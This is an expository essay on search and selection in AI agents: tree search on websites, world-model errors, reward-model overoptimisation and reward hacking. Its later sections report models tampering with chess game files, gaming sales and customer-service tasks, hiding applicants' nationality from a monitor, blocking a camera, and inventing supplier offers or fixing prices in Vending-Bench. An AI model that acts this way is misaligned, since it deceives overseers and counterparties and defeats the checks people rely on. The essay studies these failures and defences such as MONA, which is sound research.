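A browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed, so the program returns to an earlier page by resetting the whole site and repeating the actions that led there.

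Search raised the success rate from 18.9 to 26.4 percent on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, a test that requires agents to understand images, and from 15.0 to 19.2 percent on the 812 tasks of WebArena. People succeed on 89 percent of VisualWebArena tasks and 78 percent of WebArena tasks. In a sample of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent solved 24.5 percent without search, 32 percent when it could examine 5 pages at each step and 37 percent when it could examine 20. The success rate from choosing the best of several complete runs levelled off at about 30 percent.

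In some of the successful runs with search, the agent acted much as a person would. One task was to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, the agent added the first, went back to the homepage and failed to complete the task. With search, it typed a query, found the second product and added it.

The design also makes the search very unlikely to try rare actions. An action that GPT-4o proposes once in 10,000 samples appears among the 20 proposals at about one step in 500, and the search tries it only if it is among the five most common. AlphaGo's selection rule kept raising the priority of an untried move, but this search has no such rule. A run can still be unusual as a whole if it combines several fairly unlikely steps.

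Search can need up to 20 times as many calls to the model. The resets also work only because the researchers controlled the sites. Koh and colleagues warn that on a real website the search would have to avoid actions that are hard to undo, such as placing an order, and suggest using a classifier to block them. But many useful tasks end with such an action, so the search would have to stop just before it and guess the result.

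### Asking a language model what would happen

A *world model* is a simulator used in place of known rules, either learned from data or supplied by a language model. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o as one. Its program, WebDreamer, has GPT-4o propose several actions, describe how each would change the page, and score the imagined results. The agent takes the action with the highest score, looks at the real page and repeats the process.

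They compared it with an agent that doesn't look ahead and with their own version of Koh and colleagues' search, on 233 VisualWebArena tasks:

| Method | Tasks solved | Average time on a shopping task |
|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6% | 88 seconds |
| Predicted results (WebDreamer) | 23.6% | 179 seconds |
| Tree search on the site | 26.2% | 786 seconds |

Prediction gave about two-thirds of the gain from real search and took less than a quarter of the time. It also works on websites that nobody can reset. On 100 tasks across real sites, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26 to 37 percent, though with so few tasks, some of that difference could be chance. The predictions seem to matter, because the gain was much smaller when GPT-4o rated the proposed actions without first predicting their results.

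WebDreamer did best when it predicted one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three steps. GPT-4o tended to choose actions that suited the task in its own simulation, even when the page it had just predicted didn't offer them. As a result, every branch seemed to be going fairly well, and the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

An agent can predict the result of placing an order without placing it, so this kind of lookahead is safe in itself. But the agent then carries out the action it chooses, and if the prediction was wrong, it may detect the error too late to undo the damage.

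### Branching over copies of a computer

*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) searches over virtual machines, which are computers running as software. At each step, a model proposes several actions, and the program groups those that are nearly the same, such as two clicks close together. The original machine carries out the most common action. For each of the next few groups, another machine repeats all the earlier actions and then takes that group's action instead. The search drops the least common groups, so it too favours actions the model proposes often.

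ENVS has no value network, no visit counts and no formula like AlphaGo's for choosing where to search next. These depend on being able to revisit a position quickly and often, but each branch in ENVS is a running computer with real delays. ENVS uses fixed limits on the number of branches to limit the time and computation. At the end of each run, a test program checks whether the agent has completed the task.

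The team used the search only to collect training data. They trained a small model on the successful runs, then tested it without search on 300 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary desktop programs. The share of tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 22.7 to 30.3 percent overall, from 73.3 to 87.2 percent on the 86 tasks used for collecting data, and from 2.3 to 7.5 percent on the other 214. A more conventional reinforcement learning method reached 26.7 percent overall and used about a third more computing time.

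An agent can safely delete files on a copied machine if everything the task affects is inside the copy. A virtual machine that includes the agent's email program, for example, still doesn't include the supplier who will answer the email. The team left out 68 of OSWorld's 368 tasks, 13 because a reset didn't reliably restore the machine and 55 because they depended on web services the set-up couldn't reach.

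Stronger models have since brought much higher scores on OSWorld, where people succeed on about 72 percent of tasks. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) has an agent attempt each task ten times and selects the best run. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), the method summarizes the actions in each run and their effects, and another model compares the summaries. Selection raised the success rate with GPT-5 from 62.6 to 69.9 percent, and a mixture of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6 percent. This works on virtual machines, but on a real computer repeated attempts could repeat actions such as sending an invoice.

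*Agent Alpha* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search with GPT-5.2 and reaches a success rate of 77.3 percent. This is 4.7 points higher than the best result from *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, but the two systems used different models, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of tree search. Training can also achieve much of this performance. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a fairly small model's success rate from 41.8 to 68.7 percent. So search helps agents complete computer tasks, but we can't tell from a success rate whether the successful runs were unusual.

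### A world model that passed its checks and lost

A language model can also write a simulator by turning the rules of a game into code, which an ordinary tree search then uses to look ahead. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) asks whether such a simulator is good enough for planning if it correctly predicts every move in a sample of random games.

The main test used a small chess-like game with an added rule. If both sides still have their general after 100 turns, the side with more material wins. This rule decides only about 2.5 percent of random games, but it decides about half of the games between competent players. A sample of 40 random games therefore has a good chance of missing it:

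0.975^40 = 0.36

A simulator without the rule passes the check whenever the sample contains no case where the rule applies. The simulator was right more than 98 percent of the time on the positions that its planner visited. Yet its planner scored 40.4 percent over 2,400 games against a planner with the full rules, counting draws as half, compared with 49.5 percent when both planners had the full rules.

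The result was worse when a language model wrote the code from the incomplete rules. Nine of its 20 programs passed the check, and their planners scored 34.5 percent. Giving the model more example moves didn't help, because it translated the rules it had read and didn't infer the missing one.

Aguilar Martín designed the rule to be rare in random play but important in competent play. In three games without such a rule, every program that passed the check was also accurate on almost all the positions the planners visited. The problem arises when the check and the planner cover different situations. This mismatch seems likely for an agent looking for unusual plans, since most records of the world describe ordinary behaviour.

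The remedy is to test the simulator on the kinds of situations the planner will encounter. In another invented game, a faulty simulator passed all 8,156 checks from random games, but the planner using it then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a competently played one exposed the fault.

### Accurate predictions and correct rankings

A planner uses a simulator's predictions to compare options, so a simulator with larger errors can still lead to better choices. Suppose plan A has an 80 percent chance of success and plan B has a 70 percent chance. One simulator predicts 50 percent for A and 40 percent for B. Both predictions are off by 30 points, but the planner still picks A. Another simulator predicts 74 percent for A and 76 percent for B. Both predictions are off by only 6 points, but the planner picks B, the worse plan.

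*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model *exploitable* if it rates one policy above another when the real environment would rank them in the opposite order. The paper considers all policies, including those that change over time. It proves that if a model rates any two of them differently, it either ranks every policy as the real environment does or reverses at least one pair. Such a model's ranking errors therefore can't all be harmless ties between policies that differ in reality.

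The proof shows only that a reversed pair exists. The difference between the two policies may be tiny, or no planner may ever consider them. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead the planner can look while keeping the loss from any reversal below a chosen size.

### More steps and more search

Suppose a simulator predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets every step of a forecast right is then:

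5 steps: 0.95^5 = 77%
20 steps: 0.95^20 = 36%
50 steps: 0.95^50 = 8%

To get nine in ten 50-step forecasts wholly right, the simulator would need to be 99.8 percent accurate at each step.

Many of the simulator's errors don't matter, so its average forecast may still be good enough. But a search selects the plan with the best predicted result, which may be one the simulator overrates.

Suppose an agent is planning how to move a company's records to new software. An ordinary plan succeeds 50 percent of the time, and one plan in 100 succeeds 90 percent of the time. The simulator predicts both correctly. One plan in 10,000, however, depends on an export button that doesn't exist. The simulator gives that plan a 99 percent chance of success, and it always fails. If the agent draws plans independently and keeps the one with the best forecast, this is what happens on average:

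| Plans compared | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 54% |
| 100 | 76% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 33% |

More search helps at first because the agent finds better plans. With further search, it mostly finds plans that the simulator overrates, so the predicted results keep improving while the actual results get worse. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss a simulator error that affects one plan in 10,000.

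Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found this pattern with world models that predict how a scene will change. In a task called Wall, the agent must go through a door between two rooms to reach a target. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples new sequences near those, and repeats. The resulting plan succeeded 56 percent of the time after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The predicted result kept improving, and no score the team tried reliably separated the failing plans from the successful ones.

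Tian et al. tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent. The Wall task is an extreme case, partly because some position labels in the model's training data didn't match the images.

The team also found a remedy that takes little compute. A small network estimates which actions would have led from each predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match those estimates. This raised success on Wall from 39 to 76 percent after the full 30 rounds.

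A stronger planner doesn't always exploit a simulator's errors more. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its reward by almost the same amount. With the shortest lookahead, the overestimate ranged only from 2.05 to 2.19 points. The paper finds no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimiser, which adjusts a plan in the direction that most improves its predicted reward, increased exploitation of the model compared with sampling alone.

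Search can help a great deal when the simulator is accurate. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) applied tree search to a robot policy trained by imitation. Search raised the policy's success rate by about 27 percentage points, to 87.4 percent. With three times as much search time and a learned estimate of each position's value, the rate reached 91.6 percent. The planner's simulator was also the test environment, so the robot's situation was much like AlphaGo's.

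These experiments used visual world models and simulated robots, so they are only indirect evidence about language models that predict websites. The closest evidence for language models is that WebDreamer became less accurate when it looked further ahead. Koh and colleagues' agent improved steadily with more search, but this doesn't conflict with WebDreamer's result, because their agent visited real pages and so couldn't be misled by errors in predicted ones.

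### Revising the plan along the way

A planner may not need a correct 50-step forecast. People set out on long projects with only a rough idea of the later stages and adjust as they learn more. WebDreamer similarly chooses one action, looks at the result and predicts again.

How much this helps depends on whether the agent can undo its mistakes. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent chooses the right action 95 percent of the time. If it notices and reverses every mistake, it always finishes, after about 53 attempts at a step on average (50 / 0.95). If every mistake is final, it finishes 8 percent of the time. If one mistake in ten is final, each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of ending the task, and so

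chance of completing one step: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.005) = 0.9948
chance of completing all 50: 0.9948^50 = 77%

Rough forecasts can be enough for a long task when the agent sees its mistakes quickly and can reverse nearly all of them. Many computer tasks are like this, which helps explain why agents do well on them despite poor long-range predictions.

Replanning helps less when the simulator makes the same mistake each time, because new observations correct the planner's starting point but not the simulator. Tian and colleagues tested replanning on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Single plans succeeded 64 percent of the time, replanning during the task raised this to 70 percent, and adding their check on the predicted actions raised it to 81 percent.

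Aguilar Martín's chess-like game is a harder test for the reply. The planner searched again from the true position before every move but still lost more often than it won. Nothing on the board revealed the missing rule until the game ended, when it was too late to collect more material.

An agent running a company's computers could fail in the same way. Suppose it cancels the backups to save money because its simulator underestimates how often disks fail. Even if it reviews the decision every morning, the savings will look real until a disk fails. Revision also gives little protection when a plan depends on one large irreversible step, because the agent has to rely on its forecast when deciding whether to take that step.

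## Choosing the best of many answers with an imperfect scorer

An agent can choose badly even when it doesn't have to predict anything. Suppose it has written 100 summaries of a report and must keep the best one. It has the full text of every summary, but it still needs a scorer that can distinguish a good summary from one that only sounds good.

AlphaGo's value network was an imperfect scorer too, but it learned from games whose winner the rules determined. No rule names the best summary. Developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The model gives each answer a score r, and its prediction depends on the difference between two scores:

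chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73 percent of comparisons between them, and one that scores three points higher wins 95 percent. The scorer is trained mostly on comparisons of ordinary answers, but selection relies on its scores for the most extreme ones.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as selection gets stronger. Human judgements of so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt,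 the proxy picked the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored the chosen answer.

As n grew, the proxy score of the chosen answer kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain over an average answer, α is the rate of improvement at the start, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the peak comes at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

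To see what this means in number of samples, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are unmeasured round values. The gold score is in standard deviations.

| Answers compared | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of answers. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the formula still fit when they extended n to 60,000.

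Reinforcement learning against the proxy made the gold score rise and fall in a similar way, with R = d(α − β log d). It moved much farther from the base distribution, because each update starts from the result of the last one. The gold score also peaked at a higher divergence, so a given divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Penalising divergence worked much like stopping the training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

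Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more data can help. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and no method can gain more than

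σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others, so the best a selector can do is find the top answer among those that are relevant. If all of them are relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37 percent.

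In the experiments, the best gold score that each proxy achieved grew about this slowly. The square root of log M fitted well, though for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost equally well. The theory is a simplification, because real reward models do generalise to answers outside their training data, but the results suggest that collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make strong selection safe.

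Both experiments leave out errors in human judgment, because their gold models are not people. People can prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also note that their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

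### Putting a limit on trust in the score

Even when a scorer's average error is small, choosing the highest-scored of many answers can usually yield a worthless one. Suppose a scorer is exactly right about 399 answers in 400, all of which score below 1. The remaining answer is worthless, with a true value of 0, but gets a score of 1. The root-mean-square error is only 0.05. Best-of-10 picks a worthless answer about 2.5 percent of the time, best-of-400 picks one 63 percent of the time, and best-of-2,000 picks one 99 percent of the time.

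Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a general bound of this kind. Let ε be the typical error on answers from the base distribution. Because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, the mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most nε², and their average error is at most √n · ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from a good policy is at most

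C/n + √n · ε

Here C is low when the language model often writes the kind of answer the good policy would give. More samples reduce the C/n term, since a good answer is more likely to be among them, but increase the term due to the scorer's error. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow with √n, as the bound allows.

Their alternative sets a cutoff λ and gives each answer a weight of

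max(0, score − λ) / β

The method chooses λ so that the weights average 1, then picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Answers below the cutoff are never picked, and above it the probability rises steadily with the score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.01, no answer is more than about 100 times as likely to be picked as it would be in a single draw, even if the model writes a million answers. The method resembles a quantilizer, except that the weight rises gradually with the score instead of jumping to a fixed level.

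With the best β, the shortfall is at most about √C · ε, and no method can guarantee a smaller one, except by a constant factor. Even with the best n, best-of-n can in general guarantee no better than a shortfall of about ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, when ε is 0.001, this is 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the new method. The new method's guarantee also holds however large n becomes. But more samples can still worsen results that started out better than the guaranteed level, and the best β depends on C and ε, which a developer may not know.

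The team tested both methods on school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, wrote about 20,000 answers per problem, and each of four reward models scored them. Both methods then chose from random samples of up to 8,192 of these answers.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy with best-of-n | Change with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
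| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The margins of error are about one point. The new method prevented real damage with the worst reward model and made little difference with the better ones. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the team used the best β they found but kept n fixed at 8,192, where best-of-n may already have been past its peak.

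Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution varies from prompt to prompt. On some prompts, only a few answers score near the maximum (a light tail). Weights that rise linearly with the score would seldom pick one of these answers, so their method lets the weights rise exponentially, which is closer to best-of-n. On other prompts, many answers score near the maximum (a heavy tail). Picking the highest-scoring answer then gains little and risks choosing one that the scorer overrated, so the method moves toward the linear weights that Huang and colleagues use.

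The adaptive method estimates the shape of the tail from the top √n scores (32 when n is 1,024). In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of best-of-n typically rose and then fell as n increased to 1,024. Accuracy levelled off early with Huang and colleagues' method, while the adaptive method generally reached higher accuracy without the decline. Hsu and colleagues caution that the estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples. The estimate also depends only on the scores, so an accurate scorer and a badly mistaken one would lead to the same amount of caution if their scores had the same distribution.

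### When a few errors are enormous

Large errors don't by themselves make strong selection useless. Suppose that each score is the answer's true value plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If both average zero, Gao and colleagues' formula for the expected true value is

score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

With equal variances, each extra point of score raises the expected true value by half a point, so more selection never makes the chosen answer worse on average. The gold score did fall in their experiments, so something else must have caused the drop. They mainly attribute it to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every training comparison, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

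A *heavy-tailed* error can spoil selection even if it has nothing to do with the kind of answer. An error is heavy-tailed when huge values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer overrates an answer by more than t points with probability

1 / (1,000 t²)

Ninety percent of the errors are then smaller than 0.1, so the scorer looks excellent in an ordinary test. But an error above 5 occurs once in 25,000 answers, while a true value above 5 occurs once in 3.5 million. An answer that scores above 5 is therefore far more likely to have a large scoring error than a high true value.

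The table gives the average true value of the top-scoring answer. In the middle column, the scorer's errors follow a bell curve and are as large as the real differences between answers.

| Answers compared | Perfect scorer | Large bell-curve errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | about 3 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 3.1 | about 0.3 |
| 10 million | 5.3 | 3.8 | about 0.03 |

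With ten million answers, the winner's score is typically around 100, nearly all of it error. A one-point difference in true quality has almost no effect on an answer's chance of winning, so the winner is about as good as an answer picked at random. A developer who compared the two flawed scorers on 1,000 answers would choose the wrong one for a larger search.

Many scorers have a maximum score, which rules out errors this large. But many overrated answers can still get top scores, so their scores don't distinguish them from good answers.

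### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Software tests often give only two scores, pass and fail. Suppose a model is writing a program, and 1 percent of its attempts are right, 2 percent are wrong but pass the tests, and 97 percent fail. The model keeps trying until an attempt passes or it reaches a limit.

| Attempts allowed | Right program | Wrong program | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 97% |
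| 10 | 9% | 17% | 74% |
| 100 | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 67% | almost never |

A thousand attempts would contain about ten right programs and about twenty wrong ones that also pass the tests. The first program to pass therefore has a one in three chance of being right, and making more attempts doesn't change that. If developers retrained the model on every program that passed, two thirds of the examples would be wrong. An exact proof checker doesn't have this limit, because it never passes a wrong proof.

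Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They treated the original tests as the ones a developer would have, and used much more thorough hidden tests to check which passing programs were correct. For example, one program was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

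Weaker models wrote a larger share of programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. As a result, some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The wrong programs that passed were also harder to read than the correct ones, for example because they broke the requested naming rules more often.

The share of wrong programs among those that passed also rose with the number of attempts, although each attempt was independent. This happened because models solve the easy exercises within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. It can therefore be best to stop early even with unlimited compute. Suppose half the exercises are like the example above, and on the other half each attempt has a 50 percent chance of producing a right program and a 1 percent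 chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best limit is six attempts. Beyond that, the added harm on the hard exercises outweighs the added benefit on the easy ones.

Stroebl and colleagues found that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. When the assumed harm was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. The size of the effect varied, and for some models the share of wrong programs rose only gradually.

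These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would do better on such short exercises. Their accuracy would still have a ceiling, though, equal to the share of right answers among those that pass the tests. Developers can raise this ceiling with a better model or better tests, but not with more attempts. In later experiments on mathematics problems by Huang and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues, accuracy with some reward models eventually fell as the number of samples grew, instead of levelling off.

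### Plans that look good to the judge

By the same arithmetic, the judge has to be more accurate when good plans are rarer. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is brilliant, and a judge approves every brilliant plan but mistakenly approves one in 100 of the rest. Among 10,000 plans, the judge approves about 101, of which one is brilliant. An agent that carries out an approved plan therefore has about a 1 percent chance of choosing a brilliant one, however many plans it considers. For even odds, the judge would have to approve no more than one bad plan in 10,000. Yet the judge probably has the least experience with unusual plans.

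A language model may well write an excellent plan that the scorer fails to pick. A second scorer would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons may well misjudge the same plans.

An imperfect judge is still useful when somebody can check its choices more thoroughly. In the example, a person would have to investigate about 100 approved plans to find a brilliant one, rather than about 10,000 plans without the judge. At ten hours each, that is 1,000 hours instead of 100,000. But the investigation has to be much more reliable than the judge, and some plans can be checked that reliably only by carrying them out.

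The judge's mistakes also affect what kind of plan wins. Suppose a hospital asks for a plan to shorten its waiting list, and the judge reads only the summary and the predicted numbers. One plan opens a clinic on Saturdays and comes with a predicted fall of 15 percent and a warning that nurses may be hard to find. Another moves patients to a "pending review" list and comes with a predicted fall of 60 percent. If the judge doesn't notice that the patients are still waiting, the second plan wins. Even among plans that aren't misleading, selection would favour a confident forecast over a realistic one. The agent needn't intend to deceive, because with enough candidates some will happen to score well through the judge's mistakes.

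How bad such a winner would be depends on what the judge overlooks. In the model with heavy-tailed errors, the winner is no worse than average, because the errors are unrelated to the true value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the result can be far worse. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign, but prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, flawed goal about outcomes in a complex environment tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. They also find that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. This fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. However, a language model's rating of short answers is a much milder setting, and those curves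 can't show whether the conditions for catastrophe hold for real agents.

None of this shows that the winning plan would seek power. A judge's mistakes can favour plans that are vague, flattering or padded with impressive numbers, and such plans may not give anyone more power. A judge trained on human preferences might even give a low score to a plan that openly seeks power, however effective the plan would be. That protection is weaker when the plan's description leaves out the step that gains power.

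## Agents that raised their score by unintended means

The judge in the hospital example made a mistake on its own. An agent with access to a computer can also cause such a mistake, for instance by editing the records of the waiting list's length.

AlphaGo could only place stones, so it could not change the position any other way. A language model that plays a game through a command line may be able to edit the file that stores the position, and the computer treats that edit like any other permitted operation.

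Reward hacks of this kind support the inference from Go only if search or training produced them, and they support its claim about power only if the agent gained power.

### Chess against an engine that is too strong

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had language models play Stockfish, a chess engine that no human can beat. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the results. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3, and DeepSeek's R1, all trained to reason at length before answering, tampered with the game in a substantial share of trials without any hint that they should. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked that training, tried something similar only after being told in a prompt that normal play would not succeed.

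So a hint was enough for the older models to think of tampering with the files. Some people would think of it too. A programmer told to beat an unbeatable engine might well look at the files, though only a trial with human players could show how many would change them. The tampering could win the model one game but gave it nothing that lasted beyond that game.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* points out that the set-up also forces a choice between losing honestly and reaching the goal. The set-up is a single artificial task, whereas Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings. Several of these involve ordinary office work. For example, a sales agent that is short of its quota can log an invalid sale, and a customer service agent can avoid sending the feedback link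 to angry customers. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models from 2025 did so least often.

They then compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it with further reinforcement learning on reasoning. The rate of reward hacking was 32 to 170 percent higher in the versions with further training. It roughly quadrupled in the programming settings and rose by 43 percent in the others. Much of this training consists of automatically scored programming and mathematics tasks, so the larger rise in programming suggests that the training was responsible. Part of the rise occurred because some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat at them.

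Letting a trained model reason for longer is closer to AlphaGo's search, and it affected hacking less. All six models tested this way hacked more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning.

Telling agents not to use the particular exploit cut the rate nearly to zero in the sales task but much less in programming. Developers could seldom give such an instruction, because they would have to know the exploit in advance.

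One of the eight settings comes close to power-seeking. In it, an email assistant can advise its user to ignore a colleague's message recommending a better assistant. This keeps the assistant from being replaced but also protects its rating, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Hacks that take several steps

Some reward hacks need an early step that looks harmless and makes a later reward easy to collect. Farquhar and colleagues built their method, MONA, to prevent these hacks by keeping the agent to strategies that human experts can understand. They take AlphaGo as proof that agents trained by reinforcement learning will otherwise go beyond such strategies. Other researchers instead try to widen the range of strategies people can understand by helping them judge better.

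Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

reward now + expected rewards later

whereas MONA favours the action with the highest

reward now + approval

To give approval, an overseer estimates how useful an action will be later, without seeing its results. An agent trained on approval can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

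In the first MONA experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended only on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests each earn 1 point, and the program then earns 0.6 for passing 60 percent of the thorough tests or 1 for passing all the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the trivial tests because their total is higher, 2.0 against 1.6. MONA trains the first step only on the reward for the tests, which is 1 in both cases, so the trivial tests gain no advantage.

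The experiment went the same way. With ordinary training, the measured reward rose while the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. Under both methods the model tried the hack during training, so the base distribution already contained it. What differed was whether training rewarded it. (The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it explored.)

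In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor rarely penalised it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the application, the agent's performance fell sharply. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. When a Welsh and an English applicant had identical finances, it described the English applicant's figures more doubtfully.

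The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the task once it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step that doesn't push one in, so blocking the camera and pushing in a second box raises the score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead did this. An agent with MONA's single-step horizon pushed in one box and finished.

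None of these hacks is hard to understand. Programmers write easy tests for their own code, and a prejudiced loan officer can turn someone down without giving the real reason. The experiments show that training finds hacks that take several steps, but they don't show a language model reaching strategies that baffle experts. Farquhar and colleagues still rely on AlphaGo for that claim. The agent that blocked the camera escaped oversight in a small way, but gained only one extra point by doing so.

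Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because people did not foresee how good it was. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step, and it fails if approval depends on results. When the team calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan decision, the agent learned to convey nationality to the copy. The team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice and fix those systems' hacks one at a time.

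### A year of selling drinks

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and bargains with suppliers who may try to cheat it. According to TechFeed, the agent starts with $500, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score depends only on the final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents have machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

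The balance does not measure honesty, and several models used deception or price-fixing to raise it. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. Its successor Opus 4.8 mostly avoided such tactics, but Claude Fable 5 used them again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Fable 5 invented a cheaper offer from another distributor to pressure a supplier. Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing in an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

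In a round in July, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that it and its two rivals charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece 2026). It gave up about 1.5 percent of its margin on each bottle for the chance to take its rivals' customers.

People have long fixed prices and invented rival bids, so an agent that copied the business behaviour described in its training text would sometimes do the same without searching the tail. The prompt may also contribute, because the Arena's instructions include a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to the reference page *Andon Labs*. But models competing in the same match behaved differently, so training must account for some of the difference.

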